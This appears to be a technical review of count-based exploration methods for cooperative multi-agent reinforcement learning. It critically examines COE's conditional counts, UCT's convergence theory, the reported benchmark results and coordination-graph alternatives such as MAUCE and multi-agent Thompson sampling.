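| Benchmark family | Action choice (c_act) | Reward (c_rew) | Next state's value (c_boot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Particle Environment | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
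| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The search chose a scale of zero for the bonus on the next state's value in every task. In the StarCraft tasks, both bonuses that use conditional counts were zero, so the agents explored only through the bonus on complete joint actions. The search was coarse, with three random seeds per setting, so it doesn't rule out that the bonus on the next state's value helps at a scale the experimenters did not try.

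QMIX normally finds the best joint action by letting each agent maximise its own value. This no longer works with the third bonus, which depends on what earlier agents did, because each agent's choice changes the bonuses available to later agents. Letting the agents choose in turn takes little compute but may miss the best joint action.

After training, COE drops the bonus from the action rule, and each agent takes the action with its highest Qᵢ. An agent could not compute the bonus in decentralised execution because the counts depend on the global state and its teammates' current actions, and it has access to neither. The bonuses in the training targets are harder to remove because they have already shaped the learned values. If training stops while some counts are still low, these values remain somewhat optimistic.

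### Does UCT's theory carry over?

COE uses UCT's counts but estimates values differently. In UCT, the second agent would keep separate averages for each choice of the first agent, whereas COE's Qᵢ depends only on the agent's own history. Zhao and colleagues made this change because, after training, agents have to act without knowing their teammates' choices, and because UCT assumes that the full state is available at every node.

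In the climbing game, the change can keep the team from getting the best result. If the first agent takes action 1, a second agent with conditional values also takes action 1, and the team earns 11. A second agent with separate averages prefers action 3 whatever the first agent chose. Conditional counts will make the team try (1,1), but the agents may still avoid it afterwards because their values favor other actions.

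UCT's own guarantee is weaker than it first seemed. Its inventors claimed that the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of episodes grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof is incomplete. It requires the regret at the lower nodes to stay exponentially close to its mean, and this is unlikely even for an ordinary bandit. They prove convergence for a larger bonus, which grows as

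N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s, a)

At a node with 100 visits, this bonus is about the same size as UCB1's, ignoring constants, but at 10,000 visits it is more than twice as large. The proof covers problems where each action leads to one fixed next state. This fits COE's tree well, since an agent's choice determines the next node. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions in 2025. COE uses the logarithmic bonus, so these proofs would not apply to it even without the change to independent values.

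Convergence can also take a very long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree that misleads UCT and can be read as a team game. Eight agents choose in turn between two actions. If all of them take action 1, the team earns 1. Otherwise, the reward depends on which agent is first to take action 2. It is 7/8 if agent 1 is first, 6/8 if agent 2 is, and so on down to 0 for agent 8. The team therefore earns less the longer it follows the best plan before an agent deviates.

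The first agent can reliably get a reward of 7/8 by taking action 2. Action 1 gives at most 6/8 until all eight agents take it together, so the first agent mostly avoids it, and later agents have the same reason to avoid it. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an error in the original proof and gives inequalities that the visit counts must satisfy before the search first reaches the best leaf. For eight agents who try action 2 first at each new node, these inequalities imply that reaching that leaf takes more than 4,300 rounds. There are only 256 joint actions, so uniform random choice would find the best one in 256 rounds on average.

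The problem gets much worse as the tree gets deeper. With 20 levels and about a million leaves, the bound of Orseau and Munos is a stack of four exponentials, the innermost of which is about 10¹⁷. UCT's regret grows as the logarithm of time only after a delay like this one. Larger bonuses help, but not enough. If N(s) appears under a square root instead of a logarithm, which gives the same rate as the bonus from Shah and colleagues, the bound for a tree with 32 levels and 4.3 billion leaves is still 2¹⁰²⁴ rounds.

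Coquelin and Munos suggest running UCB directly on the leaves as a safer alternative. Their regret bound is proportional to the number of leaves, which is exponential in the depth but far smaller than the numbers above. In a team, the leaves are the joint actions, so this alternative requires keeping a count and a value for each joint action.

Most trees are not designed to mislead the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player games in which every move adds to or subtracts from a final total. The number of episodes it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. A good early move raises the total whatever comes later, so averages near the root are informative. Conditional counting should likewise work best where one agent's good action helps at least a little even when its teammates choose badly. A task that rewards only perfect coordination lacks this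 property, and one that penalises near misses can resemble the misleading tree.

### The order of the agents

Zhao and colleagues order the agents by identity number, but any other fixed order would be equally valid. In the two-agent game, if the second agent chose first, the team would play (1,1) and then (1,2), and find the reward in round two instead of round four.

In a larger team, the order of the agents can make a large difference. If ties go to the lowest-numbered action, eight agents with three actions each go through the joint actions like the wheels of an odometer until they receive a reward. The first agent changes its action every round, the second every three rounds, and the eighth takes action 1 for the first 2,187 rounds. If the reward required only that the eighth agent take action 2, the team would find it in round 2,188, or in round 2 if that agent chose first.

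Breaking ties at random would solve this, since the last agent would then choose at random in every new branch and find its rewarding action in three rounds on average. COE's agents instead break ties by learned value. In a branch that is new to the team, all of an agent's actions have the same bonus, and its learned values do not depend on the earlier agents' choices, so it prefers the same action in every new branch until training changes those values. Late agents may therefore explore much less than early ones. A program could shuffle the agents' order between episodes without extra memory, because the table of joint counts contains the conditional counts for every order.

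Counts also get smaller for agents that choose later. If each agent has three actions and choices are evenly spread, 1,000 visits to one state give each of the first agent's actions a count of about 333. For each combination of earlier agents' choices, the fourth agent's actions have an average count of 12 and the eighth agent's have an average of 0.15, so most of the eighth agent's counts are zero.

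Choosing in turn also doesn't shorten the search when only one joint action earns a reward and the others provide no information about it. The team avoids repeats but needs as many tries as with joint counts. A method can do less work if it accepts a weaker result. *NonZero* (2026), a tree search for teams, looks for a joint action that no single agent or pair of agents can improve much by changing their actions. In the climbing game, this rules out (2,2), because the two agents can do better by switching to (1,1) together. But if only one of 6,561 joint actions earns a reward, 6,432 of the others also meet this condition, because at least three agents would have to change their actions to get the reward.

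### The Bernoulli game

Zhao and colleagues also tested conditional counts, without neural networks, in their repeated Bernoulli game, where each reward is 1 or 0. One of the 6,561 joint actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the others do so with probability 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The team compared four forms of UCB, including one with separate counts and averages, in plots that run to about 20,000 rounds.

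| Variant | What the average reward is based on | What the count is based on |
|---|---|---|
| DepRew-DepOpt, which is UCT | Own action, given earlier agents' actions | Own action, given earlier agents' actions |
| IndRew-DepOpt | Own action only | Own action, given earlier agents' actions |
| IndRew-IndOpt | Own action only | Own action only |
| UCB-Cen | Complete joint action | Complete joint action |

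Zhao and colleagues report that both variants with conditional counts quickly settled on the best joint action in all three versions, unlike the variant with separate averages and separate counts. They included UCB-Cen only as a reference, because a team can't split it into policies for individual agents. They conclude that conditional counts are important and that conditional values may be unnecessary. COE uses conditional counts without conditional values.

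The game is a favourable test of that combination because, unlike the climbing game, it has no penalties for failed coordination. In the version where only the best joint action earns a reward, the first success gives each agent a positive average for its correct action and leaves its other averages at zero. Separate averages are therefore enough to bring the team back to the best joint action.

The reported speed is also hard to reconcile with the size of the game. On average, a team needs at least 3,281 rounds to try the best joint action once, which is about a sixth of the 20,000-round run. In the 0.8 version, the team must then recognise that this action is the best. Spread evenly, the rounds allow about three tries of each joint action. After three tries, the best one has a 0.73 probability of having paid every time, but about 3,360 of the inferior ones will also have paid every time.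 Concentrating on the joint actions that start well would improve the odds, but finding the best one within 20,000 rounds would still take a lot of luck. Conditional counts record what the agents have tried, but in this game they give no extra information about which joint actions pay.

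## How well does counting in turn work in experiments?

The Bernoulli game has a single state and no neural networks, so it can't show whether conditional counts help in the longer tasks researchers usually give QMIX. Zhao and colleagues tested COE on nine such tasks and concluded that it outperforms the leading exploration methods of the time on tasks where exploration is hard. Their results support this conclusion well for a food-collecting game, but much less clearly for the other tasks.

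Three of the nine tasks come from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, where agents move in two dimensions under simple physics. Two of these, Sparse Spread and Sparse Tag, reward the agents only when they complete the task together, while the third, Adversary, does not have this restriction. Four tasks come from Level-Based Foraging, where agents are rewarded only when they pick up food. The last two are battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the easy 2s-vs-1sc and the hard 3s-vs-5z. Both are poor tests of exploration because they give frequent rewards and the fighting starts at once. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say they included the battles to assess coordination when each agent sees only part of the map.

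The experiments compared COE with QMIX using epsilon-greedy exploration; EMC, which rewards agents for situations they predict badly; and MAVEN, which has the team follow a shared random signal. Like COE, all of them build on QMIX. Each method trained for four million time steps on each task, with five random seeds (separate runs that differ only in their random numbers). Each run was evaluated 41 times, once every 100,000 steps, with 100 test episodes each time.

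The study reports average and maximum return. The average return is the mean over all 41 evaluations, so it depends on how fast a method learns as well as how good it gets. The maximum return is the highest of the 41 results after averaging the five seeds at each evaluation.

### What a foraging score means

The names of the foraging tasks describe their size. In 15x15-4p-3f, four agents (the "p" is for players) look for three food items on a 15 × 15 grid. Every agent and item has a level. To pick up an item, agents must stand next to it and take the loading action in the same time step, and their levels must add up to at least the item's level.

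Suppose agents of levels 2 and 3 are standing beside an item of level 5. Each agent has six actions: four moves, waiting and loading. If both choose at random, they load together with probability 1/36, and each has a good chance of moving away before that happens. However, an agent of level 3 can collect an item of level 2 or 3 alone, so a team may get some reward before it learns to cooperate.

The game scales its rewards so that collecting all the food earns 1. On 15x15-4p-3f, COE averaged a return of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for EMC and 0.19 for QMIX. These averages are low partly because they include the early evaluations, when no method had learned much. COE's maximum return on this task was 0.93, and a team that improved steadily from 0 to 0.93 would average about 0.47.

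The table shows maximum returns with 95% confidence intervals. For the two StarCraft battles it shows the maximum win rate instead.

| Task | COE | QMIX | MAVEN | EMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 22.68 ± 0.80 | 22.70 ± 1.61 | 23.52 ± 1.50 | 22.03 ± 2.12 |
| Sparse Tag | 1.60 ± 0.41 | 1.16 ± 0.29 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 1.23 ± 0.35 |
| Sparse Spread | 2.11 ± 1.86 | 1.46 ± 0.28 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 1.31 ± 0.92 |
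| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-3f | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| StarCraft 2s-vs-1sc (wins) | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
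| StarCraft 3s-vs-5z (wins) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.30 | 0.87 ± 0.16 | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

COE is clearly ahead on the three larger foraging grids, where its interval doesn't overlap with any competitor's. On the small grid and the easy battle, nearly every method comes close to the best possible score, so COE has little room to do better. On Adversary, COE is slightly behind QMIX.

The results on the two sparse particle tasks are too uncertain to show that COE is better. COE's interval on Sparse Spread runs from 0.25 to 3.97, which includes the mean of every competitor. On Sparse Tag, it leads QMIX by 0.44, but that difference is uncertain by about ±0.50.

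QMIX may also have been a weaker baseline than it had to be. Its epsilon fell from 1 to 0 over the first 50,000 steps, so the agents took no random actions for the remaining 98.75% of training. The only alternative in the hyperparameter search was a decline to 0 over 200,000 steps. COE's bonuses fade gradually and keep some exploration going, so part of its lead over QMIX may come from exploring for longer, regardless of what it counts.

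### The variants

Zhao and colleagues also ran four variants of COE to find out which parts matter. UCB-Ind replaces the conditional counts with separate counts for each agent. UCB-Cen adds a bonus to the reward, based on the count of the joint action, but none to action choice.

The other two give each agent a value function that depends on the earlier agents' choices, as in UCT. Since agents can't observe those choices after training, each agent also learns an ordinary value function, which it uses in the evaluations. COE-Cond-CQ trains each agent's values through QMIX's mixing network, and COE-Cond-IQ trains them without one.

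| Task | COE | UCB-Ind | UCB-Cen | COE-Cond-IQ | COE-Cond-CQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 22.68 ± 0.80 | 23.16 ± 1.28 | 23.02 ± 0.93 | 19.18 ± 1.70 | 24.14 ± 0.83 |
| Sparse Tag | 1.60 ± 0.41 | 1.28 ± 0.31 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.18 | 1.98 ± 0.77 |
| Sparse Spread | 2.11 ± 1.86 | 1.51 ± 1.06 | 1.80 ± 1.15 | 0.99 ± 0.85 | 1.46 ± 1.05 |
| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
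| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.31 ± 0.14 | 0.36 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-3f | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.15 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.07 |
| StarCraft 2s-vs-1sc (wins) | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.38 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| StarCraft 3s-vs-5z (wins) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.45 | 0.61 ± 0.37 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |

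COE-Cond-CQ has a higher maximum return than COE on Adversary and Sparse Tag. The advantage is probably real on Adversary, where the intervals barely touch, but the Sparse Tag intervals overlap widely. One variant also had a better average return than COE on Sparse Tag, at 0.83 against 0.65.

Conditional values lower returns in foraging. COE-Cond-CQ reaches less than half of COE's return on 15x15-4p-5f and about two-thirds of it on the other two large grids. One plausible reason is that the agents gather experience with one set of values and are evaluated with another. During training, a second agent can respond to the first agent's choice to load, but during evaluation it must anticipate that choice. COE avoids this mismatch in its learned values, although its bonus still depends on earlier choices during training.

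### Settings that switch the conditional bonus off

COE's tuned settings for StarCraft leave out both conditional bonuses. Each agent then simply takes the action with its highest Qᵢ, and the training target becomes

y = r + c_rew / √N(s, a) + γ max Mix[ Qᵢ(τᵢ′, aᵢ′) ]

UCB-Cen has the same definition. In StarCraft, the two methods also share a bonus scale of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.0005. According to the published settings, they differ only in how finely they distinguish states. The program compresses each global state into a string of bits and counts the strings instead of the states. COE used 8 bits, which allow 256 strings, and UCB-Cen used 16, which allow 65,536.

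On the harder battle, COE had an average win rate of 0.45 and UCB-Cen had 0.25. If the code follows the formulas, conditional counts can't explain this difference, because neither method used them. The coarser state codes may have helped COE, since their counts grow faster and the bonus fades sooner. The difference could also be luck, since UCB-Cen's maximum win rate has an interval of ±0.37, which suggests that some of its five seeds learned to win and others hardly did.

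The hyperparameter searches suggest that the difference between COE and UCB-Cen is due to luck. Both methods tried 8 and 16 bits with the same learning rates and reward bonuses, so each search included the setting that the other one chose. The 8-bit setting did better than the 16-bit one in COE's search and worse in UCB-Cen's. If the algorithms are identical at these settings, the experimenters ran the same comparison twice and got opposite results. Each search used only three seeds per setting.

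UCB-Ind's action bonus was zero in StarCraft too, so its results there don't test separate counts for action choice either. COE-Cond-CQ used conditional counts there, with an action bonus scale of 0.05, and won 98% of its games on the hard battle at its best evaluation. COE won 97% without conditional counts.

The particle tasks allow a cleaner comparison because COE and UCB-Cen use the same learning rate, 8-bit codes and reward bonus there, and differ only in COE's conditional action bonus, which has a scale of 0.01. Adding this bonus changed the maximum return by +0.16 on Sparse Tag (uncertainty about ±0.41), +0.31 on Sparse Spread (±2.2) and −0.34 on Adversary (±1.2). These results provide no clear evidence that the conditional bonus helps, though five seeds could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect.

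COE did without the bonus on the next state's value. Three of the variants could also use this bonus, but in seven of their nine searches the best scale for it was zero. In the other two, UCB-Ind in foraging and COE-Cond-CQ in StarCraft, the best scale was the smallest nonzero value tried.

### Why foraging is the best evidence

COE had its clearest lead in Foraging. This was also the only suite where its exploration depended on conditional counts alone, because it used only the bonus on action choice.

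Still, separate counts account for much of that lead. On 15x15-4p-3f, the maximum return is 0.51 for QMIX, 0.75 for UCB-Ind and 0.93 for COE, so separate counts provide 0.24 of the 0.42 gain. They also provide more than half of the gain on the other two large grids.

Separate counts are useful for the parts of foraging that need no coordination, even though they barely beat random choice in the small games. Foraging involves a lot of walking, and an agent can learn to reach food and pick up some items on its own. Conditional counts should matter most when several agents are already next to an item that needs all of them.

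The remaining gap between UCB-Ind and COE best measures what conditional counts add. COE leads on all three large grids, but the intervals are separate only on 15x15-4p-3f. Its lead is 0.17 (uncertainty about ±0.22) on 15x15-4p-5f and 0.08 (about ±0.13) on 15x15-3p-5f.

COE and UCB-Ind also differ in more than the type of count. In foraging, they had the same action bonus scale and learning rate, but UCB-Ind used 12-bit codes instead of 16-bit ones and added a reward bonus and a bonus on the next state's value. On 15x15-4p-3f, the two methods without a reward bonus, COE and COE-Cond-IQ, have the highest returns of the five, so the reward bonus may have lowered the others' returns. On 15x15-4p-5f, however, COE-Cond-IQ does worse than both UCB-Ind and UCB-Cen. The search over UCB-Ind's settings included COE's exact combination, but another combination worked better with separate counts, which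 makes the comparison fairer. An experiment that changed only the type of count would be more decisive.

Counts are lower for agents that choose later, and in foraging this already matters with four agents. With 16-bit state codes and six actions per agent, there are about 85 million combinations of state code and joint action. If four million steps were spread evenly over all the codes, the average count would be about 10 for the first agent's actions, 1.7 for the second's, 0.28 for the third's and 0.05 for the fourth's. Real visits are far from even, so familiar situations will have much higher counts, but in unfamiliar ones the bonus will often give the later agents no guidance.

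Foraging also suits COE because its tasks are fully observable by default, so each agent sees the same global state that the program counts. In the particle tasks, agents can see almost everything. StarCraft is the only suite where each agent has a narrow view, and there the search turned off COE's conditional bonuses. The main method's conditional action bonus therefore has no reported test under severe partial observability, although QMIX is usually used to train agents that will act on partial views.

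### Tuning, seeds and memory

The experimenters tuned each method on one task per suite and used the best settings for the whole suite. They tried 234 combinations of settings for COE, 21 for EMC and 6 for QMIX. With three seeds per combination, that is 702 tuning runs per suite for COE and 18 for QMIX.

COE has more settings to tune, so some imbalance in tuning is natural. But the larger search also gave COE more chances to find settings that happened to work well on a particular benchmark suite, and it is unknown how much a similar search would have improved QMIX. Practitioners with time to try only a few settings can expect weaker results than those published.

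The experimenters tuned settings on three of the nine reported tasks (Sparse Tag, 15x15-3p-5f and 3s-vs-5z), which favours whichever method gained most from tuning. They did not tune on 15x15-4p-3f, where COE has its strongest foraging result, or on 15x15-4p-5f, where it leads. These two results are better evidence than the StarCraft win rate on 3s-vs-5z.

Five seeds are few for methods whose runs can either succeed or fail completely. EMC's win rate on 3s-vs-5z was 0.27 ± 0.37, so it is hard to predict how a sixth run would do. The maximum return also favors methods whose results fluctuate, because it takes the best of 41 evaluations. The average return doesn't have this bias, and COE still leads on 15x15-4p-3f by that measure.

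Zhao and colleagues concede that memory is a limitation, but it was manageable at this scale. A full table for 15x15-4p-3f would take about 340 megabytes at four bytes per count, and a program that stores only the joint actions it has seen needs at most four million entries. With eight agents and the same six actions, the full table would take about 440 gigabytes. The largest team in the foraging and StarCraft tasks has four agents, so the study does not show whether COE's advantage holds for a team of eight.

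### Later work

No other group appears to have published results for COE, though papers on team exploration have kept appearing. *AIR* (2024), for example, compares its method with MAVEN and two methods that divide roles or subtasks among the agents, but not with COE. Its StarCraft battles include two, one with six agents and one with eight, that are among the hardest in the benchmark and require extensive exploration. MAVEN failed completely on both. These battles would test COE much more strongly than 3s-vs-5z.

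Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) came closest to checking the foraging results, in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*. They ran EMC on six foraging tasks for ten million steps with six seeds, and it improved on QMIX only in the least sparse one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, EMC clearly beat QMIX on 15x15-4p-5f, with a maximum return of 0.50 against 0.33.

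The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Kontogiannis and colleagues studied agents that can't see the whole state, mostly in tasks that limit how far an agent can see. They attribute EMC's failure to its dependence on early random behaviour, which rarely earns rewards on such tasks and so produces misleading bonuses. COE's bonus does not depend on early rewards, but the contrast shows that a method's lead over QMIX in one version of foraging may disappear in another.

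Counting may also fall short in tasks that punish failed coordination. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind COE, trained agents on the climbing game, repeated 25 times per episode. MAVEN earned 175, which corresponds to settling on the pair of actions worth 7. Their own method, which learns only from outcomes that are better than expected, earned the maximum of 275. They argue that optimism about rarely tried actions may not be enough here, because the agents must also stay optimistic about actions that have already turned out badly.

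The same group had more success with another count-based method, from *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On a version of the box-pushing task that penalises agents for not pushing together, this method and the group's own both earned the maximum of 1.6, while a standard baseline earned nothing. The group did not run COE on either task, and describe it as designed for discrete states and actions and hard to scale to complex tasks where both are continuous, such as controlling the joints of a simulated robot.

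## Can a team avoid counting every joint action separately?

A table of joint counts needs k^n cells per state because any combination of actions might have its own distinct effect. But in many real teams, each agent affects only a few others. In a wind farm, for example, a turbine slows the wind for the turbines just behind it and hardly affects the rest. If the team's reward is a sum of parts that each depend on a few agents, the team can count joint actions within each of those small groups instead.

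Verstraeten, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures*, write such a reward as

R(a) = Σ R_e(a_e)

where e runs over groups of agents, which may overlap, and a_e is the combination of actions that group e takes, called a local joint action. The coordination graph records which agents influence which part of the reward.

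Suppose ten agents with three actions each form a chain, and each pair of neighbours earns its own reward. The team has 3^10 = 59,049 joint actions, but the nine pairs have only nine combinations each, or 81 local joint actions in total. Each round tries nine of these, one per pair, so nine rounds can cover all 81. For example, the agents in odd positions can take actions 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 while the agents in even positions take 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. If the rewards aren't random, the team can work out the value of all 59,049 joint actions from those nine rounds.

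The team can do this only if it sees each pair's reward separately, but the standard Dec-POMDP gives it only the total. It would then need 57 well-chosen rounds, which is still far fewer than 59,049. It needs 57 because the total depends on that many independent quantities (one constant, two for each agent and four for each pair).

The team must also find the best joint action without listing every one. Variable elimination does this by removing one agent at a time. For each action of agent 2, the program finds agent 1's best reply and records the value. It then does the same for agent 2 given each action of agent 3, and so on down the chain. Each of the nine steps compares nine sums, and the last agent has three values left to compare. In general, the computation grows exponentially with the number of neighbours an agent has when the program removes it, so the method is fast on chains and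 slow on dense graphs.

### A bonus for a sum of rewards

Bargiacchi, Verstraeten and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate with Coordination Graphs in Repeated Single-Stage Multi-Agent Decision Problems*, introduced an upper-confidence method for such graphs, called multi-agent upper confidence exploration (MAUCE). It applies to problems with a single state. In each round the team plays the joint action with the highest value of

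Σ x̄_e(a_e) + √( ½ ln(t|A|) × Σ r_e² / N_e(a_e) )

Here x̄_e is the average reward of a local joint action, N_e is its count, r_e is the most that group e can earn in a round, t is the round number, and |A| is the number of joint actions.

In the chain, suppose each pair can earn up to 1/9, the team has played 1,000 rounds, and all nine pairs in some joint action have a count of 100. That joint action has a bonus of 0.10, even if the team has never tried it as a whole. A method that counts whole joint actions would treat an untried one as completely unknown.

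A simpler method gives each pair its own bonus and adds the nine bonuses. The total is 0.30, three times as large, because this method assumes that all nine averages are too low at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the sum is usually smaller. Because the bonus falls as 1/√N, a bonus three times as large needs nine times as many tries to shrink to the same size.

The smaller bonus is harder to maximise because the square root of a sum does not split into a separate term for each pair, so ordinary variable elimination no longer works. *Controlling large scale multi-agent environments with model-based reinforcement learning* (Bargiacchi, 2024) describes a method that keeps two running totals for each partial choice, one for the average rewards and one for r_e²/N_e, and takes the square root only when it compares complete values. Before then, it discards any partial choice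 that would lose to another even if the remaining groups added as much as possible to its uncertainty and as little as possible to the other's. This finds the exact maximum but takes more computation.

If the rewards add up to at most 1 and all groups have the same range, Bargiacchi proves that the expected regret after T rounds is at most

2k^d (ln T + n ln k) / Δ² + ln T + 1

where d is the size of the largest group and Δ is the gap between the best joint action and the next best. The exponent is now the size of a group instead of the size of the team. For the ten-agent chain, k^d is 9 instead of 59,049.

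The bound grows linearly with the number of agents only if the gap Δ stays the same. In a chain, the agent at the end affects just one pair, so changing its action lowers the total by at most 1/(n − 1) of its range. The gap therefore shrinks as the chain gets longer, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³. With ten agents and a million rounds, the bound is at least about 36,000. This is much better than exponential growth, but considerably worse than "linear in the number of agents" suggests.

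Bargiacchi compared MAUCE with two other methods that use the graph. One adds up separate bonuses, and the other is a form of Q-learning with optimistic starting values and epsilon-greedy exploration. On a chain of 11 agents with two actions each, MAUCE had considerably less regret than Q-learning, and the method with separate bonuses did far worse than either. On a simulated wind farm where seven of the 11 turbines chose among three angles, giving 2,187 joint actions, the method with separate bonuses did hardly better than random choice. MAUCE led Q-learning there by about 43 units of reward after 10,000 steps and 81 after 40,000, with at most 1 unit available per step. This lead is modest, and Bargiacchi notes that finer tuning could probably improve the Q-learning results.

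MAUCE needs to know the ranges r_e in advance. For the wind farm, the experimenters had to run preliminary trials to find them.

### Thompson sampling, without a bonus

Thompson sampling explores without adding a bonus. In the version by Verstraeten and colleagues, the program keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each local joint action. Every round, it draws one value from each distribution and plays the full joint action whose local values have the highest sum. A local joint action with few tries has a wide distribution, so the program sometimes draws a high value for it and the team tries it again.

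Sampling avoids MAUCE's computational difficulty because the sampled values are ordinary numbers that add up, so standard variable elimination can find the best joint action. The amount of exploration is also appropriate, since the standard deviation of a sum of independent samples is the square root of the summed variances, the same form as MAUCE's bonus.

Verstraeten and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

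√( σ² Ã ρ T ln(ÃT) )

where σ measures the noise in the local rewards, ρ is the number of groups, and Ã is the number of local joint actions (81 in the chain). The bound grows with √T instead of ln T, but it does not get worse when two joint actions are almost equally good. It is a Bayesian bound, so it applies to the average over problems drawn from the program's initial distributions and doesn't cover the worst case.

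In the experiments, Thompson sampling clearly beat MAUCE:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Chain with rewards of 0 or 1 before scaling | Thompson sampling solved it within a few steps, while MAUCE still chose many inferior actions after 10,000 |
| Gem Mining, where villages send workers to nearby mines | MAUCE had three times as much regret after about 40,000 steps |
| Chain with skewed, unbounded rewards | Regret levelled off after about 7,500 steps with Thompson sampling and kept rising with MAUCE |
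| Wind farm | Thompson sampling achieved five times the normalised power production of earlier methods |

The wind farm result is on a normalised scale, so it does not mean five times as much electricity. Thompson sampling also had more information than MAUCE, since it was given the family of distributions the rewards came from, while MAUCE used only their range. This advantage is fair where people know roughly what the rewards look like. The skewed chain is a harder test because it violates the assumptions behind both regret bounds.

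### Splitting the bonus in tree search

MAUCE and its Thompson sampling rival deal with one-step games. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, use coordination graphs in a tree search, where actions also change the state. Each agent is a node of the graph, and an edge connects two agents whose actions affect each other's payoff. They split the value of a joint action over nodes and edges:

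Q(a) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

UCT's bonus for a joint action, c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ), can't be split this way. The pair counts do not even determine the joint count N(s, a). Suppose three agents with actions 0 and 1 have played 000, 011, 101 and 110 in state s, once each. Every pair of agents has then used each of its four combinations exactly once. The pair counts would be the same if the team had played 111, 100, 010 and 001 instead, but N(s, 000) would be 0 rather than 1.

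If the value is exactly a sum of local terms, the team does not need the joint count, because MAUCE's bonus uses only local counts. Over many time steps, however, the value is usually not an exact sum, because an agent's action can affect its neighbour now and its neighbour's neighbour later. Choudhury and colleagues therefore treat their bonuses as heuristics and test them experimentally.

Their program chooses actions with Max-Plus, a method in which neighbours exchange messages. An agent's message gives, for each action its neighbour might take, the best value available on the agent's own side of the graph. After several rounds of messages, each agent picks its own best action. This allows two places for a bonus:

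- The node bonus, c √( ln(N + 1) / N(aᵢ) ), uses the count of an agent's own action. The program adds it when the agent makes its final choice.
- The edge bonus, c √( ln(N + 1) / N(aᵢ, aⱼ) ), uses the count of a pair of actions. The program adds it to the messages.

If the program added the edge bonus in every round, the messages would carry it around any cycle in the graph and it would keep growing. The program therefore adds it only once, after the last round.

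Choudhury and colleagues compared the bonuses on a task with four networked computers. Each agent decides whether to reboot its computer, and a dead computer makes its neighbours more likely to fail. The node bonus was enough, as long as the program also kept a value for each agent's own actions. Adding the edge bonus made little difference, and the other combinations did significantly worse.

Separate counts do surprisingly well here, given that they fail in the small coordination games. But in this experiment the value of one pair doesn't depend on the others, so a good pair doesn't look bad because of its neighbours in the payoff table. Each pair also has only four combinations, and the agents soon try them all by chance. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the small differences between some of the strategies to the small number of actions. The experiment doesn't show that the node bonus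 would find a rare pair among many.

The method scales well. For 32 machines in a ring, it took about 16 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a version with variable elimination. It also planned for 48 delivery drones with ten actions each, or 10^48 joint actions, while the other tree searches ran out of memory on smaller teams. The drones earned intermediate rewards for getting closer to their goals, so the drone task tested scale more than exploration under sparse rewards.

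### When it doesn't matter which agent acts

A team can also use fewer counts when its agents are interchangeable. If eight identical agents in equivalent positions have three actions each, only the number of agents taking each action matters. There are 45 ways to divide eight agents among three actions, so the team needs 45 counts instead of 6,561.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Graph Bandits* (Paschalidis, Zhang and Li, 2024) combines this with a reward that is summed over places. Agents move around a graph of places, whose edges show where an agent can go next. If c agents are at place k, the team earns f_k(c) × X_k there, where X_k is a random reward and f_k is a weight for crowding. In the paper's simulation, 20 agents can occupy 300 places in about 3.5 × 10^49 ways, or roughly 10^31 if we count only how many agents are at each place. But only the 300 average rewards are unknown, so 300 counters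 are enough.

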